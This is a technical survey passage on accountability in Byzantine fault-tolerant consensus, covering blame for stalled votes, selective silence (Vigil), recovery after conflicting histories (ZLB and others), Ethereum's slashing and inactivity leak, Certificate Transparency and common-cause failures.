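When B reports that D's vote never arrived, A faces the kind of dispute described in the first section. It can't tell whether D withheld the vote, the network lost or delayed it, or B is lying. Logs don't settle the dispute, because B and D each write their own. *ClariNet* (2025), which presents a system for rating nodes' reputations, describes such disputes in its problem statement as one party's word against the other's.

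Delivering the vote to B again, as PeerReview's witnesses would, shows only that B accepts it now, not what happened the first time. A guaranteed delivery time would rule out loss and delay, but A still couldn't tell whether D had refused or B had lied.

### Muteness and suspicion

A simple way to detect crashed nodes is to have every node regularly send an "I am alive" message and to suspect any node that stops. A malicious node can defeat this check by sending these messages while withholding its votes. Doudou, Garbinato and colleagues (1999), in *Muteness Failure Detectors*, called this failure *muteness* and specified a detector for it. The detector has to know which messages the algorithm requires, because a mute node can still send other messages. They showed that a consensus algorithm designed for crashes could also tolerate mute nodes after a simple modification, if it used the new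 detector instead of the old one.

Muteness detectors help a node decide whether to keep waiting for another. A mistaken suspicion may waste some time, but it does little harm as long as nobody punishes the suspect. The suspicion also can't serve as evidence, because other nodes can't check it.

PeerReview handles silent nodes with challenges that any node can repeat. Correct nodes suspect a node that doesn't answer and avoid it until it does. A node that is correct but slow can also be suspected. According to Haeberlen and colleagues, if messages between correct nodes eventually get through, no correct node is suspected forever, though it may be suspected again. False suspicions stop for good only if there is also a limit on how long communication and processing take.

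A suspicion is a poor basis for confiscating a deposit, because the suspect can lift the suspicion at any time. Suspicion also does little to stop a replica that answers every challenge late. Each answer clears the replica, but only after the voting round that needed its vote has ended.

### A deadline for stalled requests

To punish a stall, a system needs a point at which the stall has definitely happened. Ordinary liveness provides none, because it promises only that the system will eventually confirm each transaction, so a pending one may still succeed. In *Accountable Liveness*, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, with Joachim Neu and Luca Zanolini, therefore define *timely liveness*, which sets a deadline. A violation occurs if, after the deadline, a transaction is still unconfirmed at more correct nodes than the number of faults the protocol normally tolerates. With 90 nodes that number is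 29, so a violation means that at least 30 correct nodes have not confirmed the transaction.

The verdict also depends on how much of the time the network is assumed to be asynchronous. In an *x-partially-synchronous* network, at most a fraction *x* of any sufficiently long period is asynchronous. If *x* is 0, the network is synchronous, and if *x* is 1, it is partially synchronous. Nodes know *x* but not when the asynchronous periods occur. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden consider it plausible that on the Internet *x* is tens of percent, messages take seconds in synchronous periods, and the "sufficiently long period" is tens of hours. They base these estimates on typical delays, the rarity of long outages and the terms of network service contracts, not on measurements of a running system.

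This assumption implies a crude guarantee that any message arrives within tens of hours. A synchronous protocol could use that as its time limit, and some synchronous protocols keep working even if almost all nodes are faulty, but every transaction would then take hours. The protocol in *Accountable Liveness* normally confirms transactions in seconds and is slow only in assigning blame for a stall. If the deadline is 20 hours, the evidence may take another 40 hours to appear.

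The main theorem is that accountability for stalling is possible exactly when *x* is below one half and fewer than half of the nodes are faulty. It applies to protocols that also give the usual guarantees on a partially synchronous network, including normal operation with just under a third of nodes faulty. Stalls are therefore a problem only when the faulty share is between a third and a half.

Evidence against a silent node is unreliable if half the nodes may be faulty. Suppose 45 of 90 nodes crash and the other 45 produce evidence against one of the crashed nodes. If the first 45 were instead correct and the second 45 malicious, the malicious nodes could ignore the correct ones, exchange exactly the same messages among themselves, and produce the same evidence against a correct node.

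The limit on *x* has a similar explanation. Suppose votes from one group of 30 nodes are missing in every odd-numbered period, and votes from another 30 are missing in every even-numbered period. The first group may have withheld its votes while the network delayed the second group's, or it may have been the other way round. If the network can be bad half the time, both explanations are possible, and the remaining 30 nodes can't tell which group to blame.

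### Majority blame

The protocol is a version of Tendermint, a relative of PBFT. In each view, a randomly chosen leader proposes a block, and the nodes vote on it twice. The protocol adds a third vote, in which a node confirms that the transactions it had seen by the start of the view have gone through. Nodes also forward every message they receive.

Nodes forward the messages they receive, so each node can work out what the others should have done. Suppose messages take at most one second in a good period. If A has a valid proposal at noon, every correct node has it within a second. A can therefore calculate when D's vote is due, and it blames D if the vote has not arrived by then. The protocol leaves longer gaps between its steps than ordinary Tendermint to make this reasoning possible.

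In a good view, correct nodes never blame each other. If a good view with a correct leader fails to confirm its block, all correct nodes blame the same group of attackers, which contains at least a third of all nodes. A faulty leader can make a view fail without this happening, so the protocol groups views into *super-views* that are very likely to include at least one correct leader. With ten views per super-view, the chance that all ten leaders are faulty is below one in a thousand.

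In bad periods, correct nodes may blame each other because of delays, so a simple count of blame can mislead. Suppose 40 of 90 nodes are faulty, and 55 of the last 100 super-views were good. Only 30 nodes must stay silent to cause a stall, so the attackers take turns, and a majority blames each attacker in about 41 of the good super-views. In the 45 bad ones, the attackers follow the protocol while the network delays the votes of the same 30 correct nodes. Those correct nodes end up with more blame than any attacker.

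The protocol therefore compares the lists of nodes that a majority blamed in each super-view. It keeps a list only if it meets two conditions:

- It names at least a third of all nodes, which is 30 here.
- It shares enough names, here at least 20, with the lists from at least half of the super-views.

All 55 good lists pass because each names at least 30 of the same 40 attackers, so any two share at least 20 names. The 45 bad lists match one another but none of the good ones, so they fail. To pass, a bad list would have to share at least 20 names with a good list, and so name at least 20 attackers.

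The rule then convicts any node that appears on more than half of the remaining lists. It never convicts a correct node, because correct nodes appear only on bad lists, which are in the minority. It always convicts at least one attacker. Even if all 45 bad lists had passed, the 100 lists would contain attackers' names at least 55 × 30 + 45 × 20 = 2,550 times, an average of about 64 for each of the 40 attackers, so at least one attacker would appear on more than half of the lists.

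Every node applies the rule to the records that nodes continuously share, then signs its accusations. Accusations from a majority of nodes form the *certificate of guilt*.

A refined version of the rule uses the value of *x* to convict more attackers. If designers plan for at most *m* faulty nodes out of *n*, the protocol convicts approximately at least

*m* − ⌊ (1 + *x*)(*m* − *n*/3) / (1 − *x*) ⌋

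nodes after a stall, where the brackets mean rounding down. For *n* = 90, *m* = 40 and *x* = 0.1, the fraction is 1.1 × 10 / 0.9 ≈ 12.2, which leaves 40 − 12 = 28 culprits. No protocol can guarantee more than 30, because 30 silent nodes are enough to cause a stall and the other ten attackers can follow the rules.

| Share of bad periods (*x*) | Culprits, *m* = 40 | Culprits, *m* = 44 |
|---|---|---|
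| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 28 | 27 |
| 1/3 | 20 | 16 |
| 0.4 | 17 | 12 |

Planning for more attackers reduces the number that the protocol is sure to catch. For *x* = 1/3, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that no method of assigning blame can do better with PBFT-style protocols. They conjecture that the same limit holds for all protocols.

### Stalls compared with conflicts

Proving who caused a stall takes stronger assumptions than proving who caused a conflict.

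| | Conflicting results | Stalled requests |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Incompatible messages signed by the culprit | Signed accusations from a majority of nodes |
| When the violation is certain | When someone compares the two results | When the deadline has passed |
| Network | Any network, even one with long delays | Bad for less than half the time |
| Faulty nodes | All but two, in suitable protocols | Fewer than half |
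| Culprits convicted | At least a third of all nodes | At most about a third, and fewer as *x* grows |
| Risk to correct nodes | None unless someone forges a signature | Conviction if the assumptions are wrong |

The last row matters most for accountability, which requires that evidence can never convict a correct node. A pair of conflicting signatures meets this requirement under any network conditions. A certificate of guilt for a stall meets it only if the network was good enough and a majority of nodes were correct. The certificate doesn't prove either condition, so someone who wasn't there can check its signatures but has to trust that both conditions held.

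### Silence towards a chosen few

Attackers can withhold votes from some nodes while behaving normally towards the others. The targeted nodes can't collect a quorum, but the others detect nothing wrong. *Vigil*, a preprint by Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), calls this *selective silence*. In the protocol just described, other nodes forward the missing votes, so the attack doesn't cause a stall. But the attackers go unpunished and can try again, and every node has to keep forwarding votes in case another node needs them.

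Cheng and colleagues prove a limit on blaming silent nodes. Suppose a system has 31 nodes and tolerates *f* = 8 faulty ones. D, the only attacker, withholds its votes from eight nodes, and all eight complain. The other 22 nodes would see the same complaints if D were correct and the eight were faulty and lying. Since the system must allow for eight faulty nodes, the 22 can't safely accuse D. If nine nodes complain and the network is synchronous, at least one complaint is honest, so D must be faulty.

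The result holds for any protocol, even on a perfect network with unlimited messages, as long as nodes can't observe each other's links. It is weaker when several nodes attack. With three attackers, the proof covers each one only if it has at most six victims, because the other two attackers already take up two of the eight places in the conspiracy.

Vigil, also based on Tendermint, makes nodes declare whose votes they received:

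1. After each round of voting, every node signs and sends out a *bitmap*, a row of 31 ones and zeros that marks the votes it received.
2. Each node draws a graph of who heard whom. A link between two nodes counts only if both confirm it, so an attacker can't gain links by claiming that its victims heard it.
3. An attacker can also claim votes it never received. If a node can't confirm such a claim from its own records, it asks for the signed vote and excludes a node that can't produce it.
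4. Nodes with too few links drop out of the graph, and this repeats until everyone left has enough. The remaining nodes forward any votes that others in the group are missing.
5. Each node signs a list of accusations against those who dropped out. An accusation counts once more than half of all nodes have made it.

The cut-off depends on how many faulty nodes the accusations are meant to withstand. In the 31-node example, Cheng and colleagues set this number to 10, so a node needs at least 31 − 10 − 1 = 20 links to remain in the group. A node that is silent towards ten correct nodes can still have 20 links. If it is silent towards eleven, it has at most 19, and a majority accuses it. If the number were set to eight, nine victims would be enough for an accusation, which matches the theoretical limit, but the guarantee would cover only eight faulty nodes.

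In a test of this example with eight attackers over real connections between Beijing and Shanghai, the other nodes had to forward 1,040 votes in every view when each attacker ignored ten nodes. When each ignored eleven, forwarding stopped because the other nodes had excluded all the attackers. Attackers who ignore only ten nodes each can therefore impose this extra work indefinitely without being accused.

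Without an attack, Vigil sent about 979 kilobytes per view, compared with 302 for plain Tendermint and 10,519 for a scheme that always forwards everything. Cheng and colleagues built the last scheme to imitate the approach in *Accountable Liveness*, which was not optimized for efficiency. Vigil's views also last about four times as long as Tendermint's. The researchers believe they could avoid most of this delay by checking one view while voting in the next, but they have not built that version.

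### Lost messages and false accusations

Vigil blames a silent node only if a majority of nodes accuse it. If at most *f* nodes are faulty, any *f* + 1 accusers include a correct one, but a correct node can be mistaken when the network loses messages. If 20 of 61 nodes are faulty and all 20 accuse an innocent node, a threshold of *f* + 1, or 21 accusers, would be reached with one mistaken accusation from a correct node. A majority is 31 accusers, which would take eleven such mistakes.

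Cheng and colleagues simulated this system at different rates of message loss. At 2 percent loss, the low bar led to false accusations against 91.2 percent of correct nodes, compared with 0.002 percent (two in 82,000 cases) for the majority bar. But the majority bar led to false accusations against 46.5 percent of correct nodes at 5 percent loss, and against all of them at 10 percent.

For this reason Vigil collects accusations over many views before convicting a node. It discards the views in which too many nodes made broad accusations, and convicts only nodes that a large majority accused in more than a set share of the rest. In a test with 46 nodes, 15 of them faulty, the connections between Beijing, Shanghai and Tokyo lost an average of 3.9 percent of messages. When a single bad view was enough for a conviction, Vigil convicted ten correct nodes. When it required accusations in at least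 16 percent of views, it convicted no correct nodes. Raising the share further let more attackers escape, and at 49 percent all of them did.

In another test, 20 of the 46 nodes were faulty, the most that the settings allowed. The method convicted one correct node when the attackers took turns and seven when the active attackers were chosen at random. Cheng and colleagues explain that more views were effectively asynchronous than the settings assumed, so their guarantee didn't apply. That explanation is consistent with their theorem, but the operator of a wrongly convicted node could still lose a deposit. Whoever sets the threshold has to estimate in advance how bad the network will be, and a wrong estimate can lead to such convictions.

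### Ethereum's inactivity leak

Ethereum, a blockchain that uses Casper FFG, penalises absence without trying to prove its cause. Casper stops making blocks final if validators with more than a third of the deposits are missing. The *inactivity leak* then gradually reduces the deposits of validators who don't take part, until the active ones hold two thirds of the remaining total. For example, if validators with 60 percent of the original deposits are active, the missing validators' share has to shrink from 40 percent of the original deposits to 30, because 60 is two thirds of 90.

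Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden call the leak a heuristic, because it has no formal specification and its guarantees are unclear. They suggest that certificates of guilt could single out the nodes responsible for a stall, so that the penalty falls on them. The leak is simpler because it penalizes absent validators without determining whether they crashed, lost their connection or stayed away on purpose, so validators who did nothing wrong also lose money.

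The leak can also weaken the protection against conflicting results. In the earlier example, a broken cable splits the network in half. On each side, the other half appears absent and the leak reduces its deposits. Once those deposits have fallen by half, the present side holds 50 of the remaining 75, which is two thirds, and can make blocks final again. If the outage lasts long enough, both sides do this, and the two final records conflict even though no validator has signed conflicting votes.

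## What happens after a node is exposed

A proof that a node misbehaved does not stop the node from sending messages or undo the damage it caused. To limit the harm, other nodes can stop dealing with it, replace it and repair the data. Its owner may also lose money or business, which should discourage others from misbehaving. Any of these steps can fail even when the proof is sound.

### Agreeing on whom to remove

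In PeerReview, each correct node independently checks the proof and stops dealing with the exposed node, so isolation needs no coordination. Replicas that vote can't each exclude a member independently, because the size of a quorum depends on the membership.

Suppose 50 of 100 replicas are faulty, and a conflict yields proof against 34 of them. Replicas that have received all 34 proofs remove those 34, leaving 66 members, and accept a result on 45 votes. Replicas that have received only four proofs still count 96 members and accept a result on 65. The attackers can now cause a second conflict. The 16 unexposed attackers and 29 correct replicas provide 45 votes for one result. The same 16 attackers, another 19 correct replicas and the 30 exposed attackers that the second group has not removed provide 65 votes for another. If all correct replicas had removed the same 34, the remaining 16 attackers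 would have been too few to do harm.

Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2025) note in *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance* that accountable protocols guarantee that proofs of misbehavior exist, but not that the correct replicas agree on the same list of culprits.

Removal also shrinks the group, and 66 replicas can survive only 21 further faults. Replacing the exposed replicas restores the margin, but a client that was offline during the change may still trust the old group. An intruder who later takes over most of the old group's members could then sign a false state on its behalf. *Accountability and Reconfiguration* solves this with signing keys that change with the membership. Correct members destroy their old keys before they move to the new group, so an intruder who arrives later can't sign for the old one.

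That system can also repair its data easily, because it handles only data whose versions can always be merged. If one client has seen the files {a, b} and another {a, c}, the merged state is {a, b, c}. Bank accounts are harder to merge. If an account holds 100 euros and two branches of the record allow withdrawals of 80 and 70 euros, the account cannot cover both.

### ZLB: honouring both branches

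Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2023), in *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities*, cover the missing 50 euros from the culprits' deposits. With 100 replicas, their system works as follows:

1. **Consensus.** The replicas vote on a block of transactions, with a quorum of 67.
2. **Confirmation.** Each replica then waits for matching messages from more replicas than the quorum. If up to 50 may be faulty, it needs 84. A conflicting result could then get votes from at most the other 16 replicas and the 50 faulty ones, which is one short of a quorum.
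3. **Exclusion.** A replica that holds proof against 34 others stops its current vote and ignores them. The rest run a separate consensus on whom to expel, and drop any further culprits they discover on the way.
4. **Inclusion.** The remaining replicas propose new members from a pool of candidates, and a fixed rule picks the same number from each proposal. The group returns to 100 members. Even if all 34 newcomers are dishonest, the share of attackers is no higher than before.
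5. **Reconciliation.** The replicas merge the conflicting blocks. If Alice has paid the same million dollars to Bob and to Carol, Bob receives Alice's money and Carol receives a million from the culprits' deposits.

ZLB starts on the next block without waiting for confirmation, because attackers could block confirmation forever by staying silent. A merchant who waits for 84 confirmations is safe against 50 attackers.

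Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli merge the branches because cancelling a payment doesn't bring back goods that a seller has already shipped. The deposits must therefore cover everything that attackers spend more than once, and this amount rises steeply with the number of attackers. In a system of 100 replicas, each branch needs 67 votes, and attackers can vote on every branch while a correct replica votes on only one. With 50 attackers, a branch needs 17 correct replicas, so the 50 correct ones can support two branches. With 60 attackers, a branch needs only seven correct replicas, which allows five branches. With 66, each of the 34 correct replicas can be on its own branch, and the same money can be spent 34 times.

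Convergence also requires that the candidate pool hold enough honest users and that attackers not take over new replicas faster than the group can expel the old ones.

Replicas can also use proofs during a vote. In *Basilic* (2022), Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli showed that replicas can expel a member as soon as it signs conflicting messages and lower the quorum to match. With an initial quorum of 67, the protocol tolerates 33 replicas that sign conflicting messages and another 33 that have crashed.

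### Keeping one branch

Gong, Camilo and colleagues (2025), in *Recover from Excessive Faults in Partially-Synchronous BFT SMR*, let one branch survive and abandon the other. Their procedure suits protocols such as Tendermint and HotStuff, in which each block builds on a single earlier one:

1. A replica that learns of a conflicting chain fetches it from the sender. It requests twice as many blocks each time until it reaches one that it already has, and then checks the chain.
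2. It chooses a branch. A branch with a *strongly committed* block in the disputed part wins. Otherwise the branch that has announced more culprits wins, and a fixed rule that compares the first differing blocks breaks a tie.
3. Replicas on the chosen branch add special blocks that name the culprits and contain the evidence, but no customer transactions. They ignore messages from the culprits from then on.
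4. Once the branch has named the culprits behind the conflict, normal work resumes.

Strong commitment protects a user from ending up on the losing branch. Every vote includes a marker, the greatest height at which the voter has voted for a conflicting block, and the vote endorses only blocks above that height. A correct replica that switches branches therefore never endorses two blocks at the same height. If up to 60 of 100 replicas may be faulty, a strong commit requires 81 endorsers. Two conflicting blocks would need 162 endorsements, but the 40 correct replicas can give one each and the 60 faulty ones two each, for a total of 160.

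Under this rule, at least 41 of the 81 endorsers must be attackers, since only 40 replicas are correct. Even after the group has expelled 34 culprits, a strong commit requires 47 of the remaining 66 replicas, more than the 40 correct ones. Gong and colleagues therefore assume that the attackers beyond the normal limit try to cause conflicts but don't withhold their votes. They argue that an attacker in a financial system gains more by keeping it running, to collect fees or spend money twice. That is plausible for attackers who want money, but not for those who want to shut the system down.

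In tests on HotStuff with 7 replicas, the additions left throughput unchanged and raised latency by about 13 percent. With 30 replicas, they reduced throughput by 4.3 percent and raised latency by about 9 percent. The replicas accepted no new transactions during recovery, and throughput returned afterwards.

### How old a result can be and still be undone

ZLB and Gong and colleagues' procedure work without a known limit on message delays, so neither can guarantee that an ordinary, unconfirmed result is safe after a given time. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that no protocol can give this guarantee on such a network once the attackers exceed the usual limit. Attackers can give two groups of correct replicas different histories for as long as messages between the groups are delayed. When the messages get through, one history has to give way, however old it is.

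A generous time limit removes this difficulty. Suppose messages always arrive within 12 hours around the time of an attack. A replica accepts results at normal speed but treats a result as strongly final only if it learns of no conflict for 24 hours after accepting it. This wait is long enough because its evidence for the result reaches every other correct replica within 12 hours, and news of any conflict comes back within another 12.

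After a conflict, every correct replica stops and sends the others a signed copy of the history it accepted. A leader proposes a list of culprits and a history to restart from, which is the longest one that appears in the reports of more than half of the remaining replicas. Every correct replica's report includes all strongly final results, and the correct replicas form a majority once the culprits are removed, so the restart preserves those results. It can undo only transactions less than 24 hours old. The replicas then resubmit the missing transactions.

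The attackers also lose members with each conflict, because the group expels the replicas that caused it. Causing the first conflict takes a third of the replicas, say 30 of 90. After those are expelled, causing another takes a third of the remaining 60, which is 20 more. Fewer than 50 attackers can therefore cause at most one conflict, and fewer than 60 at most two. If more than two thirds of the replicas are attackers, no protocol can limit both the number of conflicts and the age of the results they undo.

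| | ZLB | Gong and colleagues | Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fate of the conflicting histories | Replicas merge them and use deposits for any shortfall | One branch survives | The part that most remaining replicas share survives |
| Limit on faulty replicas | Two thirds | Two thirds | Two thirds |
| What a majority of attackers may do | Sign conflicting messages | Cause conflicts, but not withhold votes | Anything |
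| Network | Delays eventually end | Delays eventually end | Known limit on delays around the attack |

A simpler plan is to let an administrator remove the culprits and restart the system. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden object that the choice of culprits and transactions decides who loses money, and that the participants may not accept anyone's authority to choose. A company that owns all its replicas doesn't have this problem, so an administrator with good backups may be enough.

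### Recovery with a deadline

Physical processes often can't wait for a branch to be repaired. In 2011, lightning disabled communication equipment on a train near Wenzhou, China. The control centre didn't receive the train's current status, and a faulty control unit let a second train onto the same track. Forty people died in the collision.

Cai and Phan (2025), in *GEOSHIELD*, use detection instead of masking. They argue that physical processes have inertia and their control systems tolerate brief errors, so a fault does no harm if the system recovers within the tolerance. They cite tolerances of 500 milliseconds for building control and two seconds for the emergency disconnection of load in a power grid. To survive one faulty node in a region, each task needs two replicas, whereas masking needs four. The region needs at least three nodes in total so that the correct ones are a majority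 during recovery.

Within a region, messages arrive on time and recovery is quick. The replicas exchange signed results, and a node that finds a mismatch sends the others a proof of misbehaviour. They rerun the computation and exclude either the accused node or, if the accusation was false, the accuser. If a message is late, they blame the link between the two nodes, so they don't have to decide which one was silent. Every node already stores a schedule for each combination of failures and only has to switch to the matching one.

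Because warnings between regions may be lost or late, GeoShield relies instead on signed proof that recent messages were correct, which nodes send with their periodic signals. If the proof is missing, the receiving region recovers or enters a *safe mode* with reduced functions. Attackers could exploit this by delaying messages, but GeoShield assumes that two messages sent almost together between the same regions normally arrive almost together. If one arrives much later, the nodes treat its sender and receiver as suspicious, and they temporarily bar a node with too many such incidents from traffic between regions. If the assumption fails, the system may enter safe mode unnecessarily, but it stays safe.

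An attacker can prolong the disturbance by triggering faults one after another. With three faulty nodes and a recovery limit of two seconds, this can delay full recovery for up to six seconds. The design also assumes that sensors, motors and network equipment work correctly, and it needs a safe mode to fall back on, such as stopping, which is usually possible for a train but not for an aircraft in flight.

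### Does exposure deter?

Xu (2026), in *Distributed Security*, lists deterrence among the things accountability makes possible. PeerReview's freeloader experiment didn't measure deterrence. The argument for deterrence depends on four premises, and each can fail separately.

Exposing a node has a lasting effect only if its operator cannot return under a new name. *The Difficulty of Accountability*, an early text on peer-to-peer networks, describes how easily this condition fails. Mixmaster, a network for anonymous email, had about 30 known servers, whose operators risked a permanently bad reputation. But where operators use pseudonyms, one with a bad record can start again under another. *The Difficulty of Accountability* suggests two remedies: trusting each operator only in proportion to its record, or making small payments for each exchange, so that nobody risks much at a time. A third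 remedy is to require a deposit, which an operator can lose even after changing names. All three also burden honest newcomers, who have no record and may have little money.

**The loss exceeds the gain.** If an attack brings in *G*, and the attacker loses *L* with probability *p*, deterrence requires *pL* > *G*. Suppose 34 replicas have each deposited 100,000 euros and detection is certain. They lose 3.4 million, so spending five million twice is still profitable. The designers can raise the deposits, which makes the system more expensive, or limit the value of the transactions that the replicas accept before confirmation, which makes it slower. Neither measure helps if the attacker profits elsewhere, for example by betting that the currency will fall. Small committees such as those of ABC++ make the problem worse.

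Penalties don't directly deter accidental faults, or intruders, who don't care if the owner of a hacked machine loses a deposit. They can still work indirectly, because owners who stand to lose money have a reason to protect their keys and test their software. But penalties don't help with faults that reasonable care can't prevent, and they may drive out useful participants. *The Difficulty of Accountability* warns that well-meaning servers can lose their reputation too quickly over short-lived operational problems. Making the penalty small for an isolated fault and large for a coordinated one reduces that danger.

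A faulty node can lose its deposit only if the evidence against it arrives before it withdraws the money. A long waiting period before withdrawals helps only if somebody examines the evidence before the period ends.

If these premises don't hold, *The Difficulty of Accountability* suggests giving up on assigning blame and instead replicating the service widely enough to survive some faulty servers.

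### Ethereum: a penalty that grows with the number of culprits

Ethereum *slashes* a validator that breaks one of Casper's two voting rules or proposes two blocks for the same time slot. Slashing takes part of the validator's stake and removes the validator from the system. Anyone can supply the conflicting signatures, and the validator that includes them in a block receives a small reward.

Ethereum's current penalty rules date from the Pectra upgrade of May 2025. A slashed validator immediately loses 1/4,096 of its stake, which is about 0.008 ether for the standard stake of 32 ether. Before Pectra, it lost 1/32, or one ether. The designers reduced this penalty when they raised the maximum stake that earns rewards from 32 to 2,048 ether per validator, because at the old rate a single mistake with the largest stake would have cost 64 ether. A slashed validator has to wait about 36 days before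 it can withdraw the rest, and it pays the ordinary penalties for absence in the meantime.

About 18 days after the slashing, the *correlation penalty* follows. If *S* is the total stake slashed in the preceding 36 days and *T* is the total stake of all active validators, the culprit loses the fraction

min(3*S*/*T*, 1)

of its own stake. The window covers 18 days on either side of the slashing, so it includes accomplices whom others expose somewhat later.

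| Share of all stake slashed in the window | Correlation penalty on 32 ether |
|---|---|
| A single validator | Almost nothing |
| 1 percent | 0.96 ether |
| 10 percent | 9.6 ether |
| One third or more | All 32 ether |

The penalty grows with the number of validators that fail together because the danger does too. A lone validator that votes twice can't make two conflicting branches final, and usually its operator has run the same key on two machines by mistake. Making conflicting branches final takes a third of the stake, and at that level every culprit loses its whole stake. But the penalty depends only on how many validators failed together, not on why they failed. A large operator that copies one configuration error to all its machines therefore pays the same penalty as a conspiracy of the same size, and so do honest validators that share a software bug.

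Ethereum's deposit gives validators a lasting identity, since they can create new keys freely but must fund each one. The time limit for punishment is tighter, because a validator that leaves voluntarily can withdraw its deposit about 27 hours after its exit takes effect, and evidence that appears later can't be used to take any of it. A computer that has been offline for a long time therefore needs a recent checkpoint from a trusted source, because former validators could sign a false history without risk.

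Slashing doesn't repair the damage. Ethereum destroys the confiscated stake, whereas ZLB would pay it to victims. Ethereum also has no automatic procedure for choosing between two final branches, so its users and operators would have to agree on one outside the protocol.

### Certificate Transparency: evidence that nobody read

A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate signed by a *certificate authority*. A browser accepts certificates from every authority on its list, so one careless or corrupt authority can let a stranger impersonate any site. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities record their certificates in public tamper-evident logs, because browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject certificates without signed receipts from these logs. Site owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested, though the logs don't prevent an authority from issuing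 them.

In September 2025, the network company Cloudflare disclosed that Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued twelve certificates without permission for 1.1.1.1, the Internet address of Cloudflare's public service for looking up website names. Fina issued them between February 2024 and August 2025. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only when outsiders reported them in early September 2025, about 18 months after the first was issued.

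The logs worked as designed, and Cloudflare was better placed than most site owners to notice the certificates because it offers its customers alerts about new ones. But it acknowledged that its alerts had failed to cover certificates for IP addresses, and that it had not enabled them for all its own domains because they produced too much noise.

The harm was probably small. Microsoft's list trusted Fina, but Chrome, Firefox and Safari didn't, and an attacker would also have had to intercept the traffic. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. Fina said the certificates came from internal tests. If so, there was no deliberate misconduct to deter.

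Certificate authorities face a serious penalty. After repeated failures by Entrust, a large authority, Chrome stopped accepting its newly issued certificates in November 2024. Authorities can't easily return under another name, because browser makers vet new ones before trusting them. The weak point is delay, since public evidence shortens an attack only if someone is looking for it.

### What can be undone

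The other nodes can completely undo a fault only if its effects consist of records that they still control, and only under three conditions:

- An intact copy or a shared earlier history still exists.
- Enough correct nodes remain to agree on it. In the recovery procedure of Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, this means that fewer than two thirds of the replicas were faulty at the start and that messages arrive within the assumed limit.
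- Nobody has yet acted irreversibly on the wrong record. In a physical system, the nodes must recover before the process leaves its safe range.

If someone has already acted on the record, the culprits' deposits may still compensate the victim. This works only if money can make up for the loss and the deposits are large enough and still locked when the evidence appears. For example, a seller who has shipped the goods can receive the price from a culprit's deposit.

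No later step can recall a disclosed secret, recreate a document whose last copy is gone or reverse an injury, so in these cases exposing the node can only limit repeats of the fault. The recovery procedures also start only when there is a conflict, so they do nothing when all replicas accept the same wrong result.

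## When every copy fails together

In a *common-cause failure*, several copies of a component go wrong together because they share a defect, an input or a dependency, and this may produce no conflict. For example, the copies may run the same faulty program, read the same wrong price, or rely on the same broken clock.

Suppose the four replicas of the account all run a program that checks the balance too early when two withdrawals arrive in the same millisecond. The account holds 100 euros, withdrawals of 80 and 70 arrive together, and every replica pays out both. All four sign the same result, so the customer sees a unanimous vote. Proving that something went wrong depends on what an investigator can compare the result with.

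### Contradictions, wrong answers and wrong judges

Two incompatible signed statements prove that the node that signed them is faulty, whichever statement is true, so the proof is just as strong when a shared cause affects many nodes. If a bug makes 98 of 100 replicas vote for both "80 first" and "70 first", a suitably designed consensus protocol still proves at least 34 of them faulty. PeerReview exposes forked logs in the same way, without using the reference implementation. Because the proof doesn't show whether the cause was a bug or a conspiracy, Ethereum's correlation penalty treats them alike.

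Each replica signed only one result for the overdrawn account, so accountable consensus finds no contradiction, and the certificate looks just like one for a correct result. PeerReview can still expose all four replicas if one witness has a correct program. When the witness replays a replica's log, its program rejects the second withdrawal, and the mismatch with the log proves that the replica is faulty.

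Only nodes that also have a correct program will accept that proof. Haeberlen and colleagues state that a node's detector is reliable if and only if the node has a valid copy of the program that all nodes are supposed to run, and they suggest getting a signed copy from a trusted authority. A node with the faulty program that repeats the replay gets both payments again, so it rejects valid evidence. If it audits a correct node that refused the second withdrawal, it finds a mismatch and exposes the correct node as faulty.

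If the witnesses and the reference implementation have the same bug as the replicas, every replay reproduces both payments and every log passes. The reference implementation defines correct behaviour, so no node counts as faulty and all of PeerReview's guarantees hold, but the account is still 50 euros overdrawn. The fault is in the protocol, as it is when a node obeys the rules while defeating their purpose, but here nobody meant to exploit it.

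| What the copies do | Accountable consensus | PeerReview |
|---|---|---|
| Sign contradictory statements | Convicts at least a third of the replicas, in suitable protocols | Exposes the nodes that forked their logs |
| Agree on a wrong result, while a witness has a correct program | Finds nothing | Exposes every copy, to nodes that have a correct program |
| Agree on a wrong result that the witnesses' programs also produce | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |

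A wrong input that all the replicas share has the same effect as a shared bug in the reference implementation. If they all read a false exchange rate from one service, even a witness running a correct program confirms their results, because the log contains the false rate. A defect in shared signing software is worse if it makes private keys easy to guess, because outsiders can then forge signatures, and contradictory signed messages no longer prove that a node is faulty.

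### More witnesses and more replicas

Designers usually respond to unreliable parts by adding more of them. PeerReview's formula for the number of witnesses treats each witness as an independent draw from a population in which a fraction *p* is faulty. With a shared bug, *p* becomes the fraction of nodes that run the affected program, which may be nearly all of them. For 1,000 nodes and a one-in-a-million chance that any node has only faulty witnesses, the numbers are as follows:

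| Faulty nodes | Witnesses per node, by the formula | Witnesses per node for certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9 | 100 |
| 90 percent | 197 | 900 |
| 99 percent | 2,062 | 990 |

The last witness count is more than twice the number of nodes in the system, and more than certainty requires, because the formula allows the same node to be drawn repeatedly. Repeats hardly matter for nine witnesses but do for hundreds. Without them, about 870 witnesses meet the target, so each node would need nearly all the others as witnesses. If all the nodes run the affected program, *p* is 1, its logarithm is zero, and no number of witnesses is enough.

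Even a small chance that every copy has the same bug invalidates the calculation. Suppose 10 percent of nodes are faulty for unrelated reasons, and there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that every copy of the program contains an undiscovered bug. The risk of missing a fault then can't fall below one in a thousand, whether a node has nine witnesses or 900. That is a thousand times the designer's target of one in a million.

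Masking is subject to the same limit. Suppose each of four replicas fails on 1 percent of requests. The group can outvote one failure, so it is outside its guarantee when two or more replicas fail on the same request. If failures are independent, the probability is

1 − 0.99⁴ − 4 × 0.01 × 0.99³ ≈ 0.0006,

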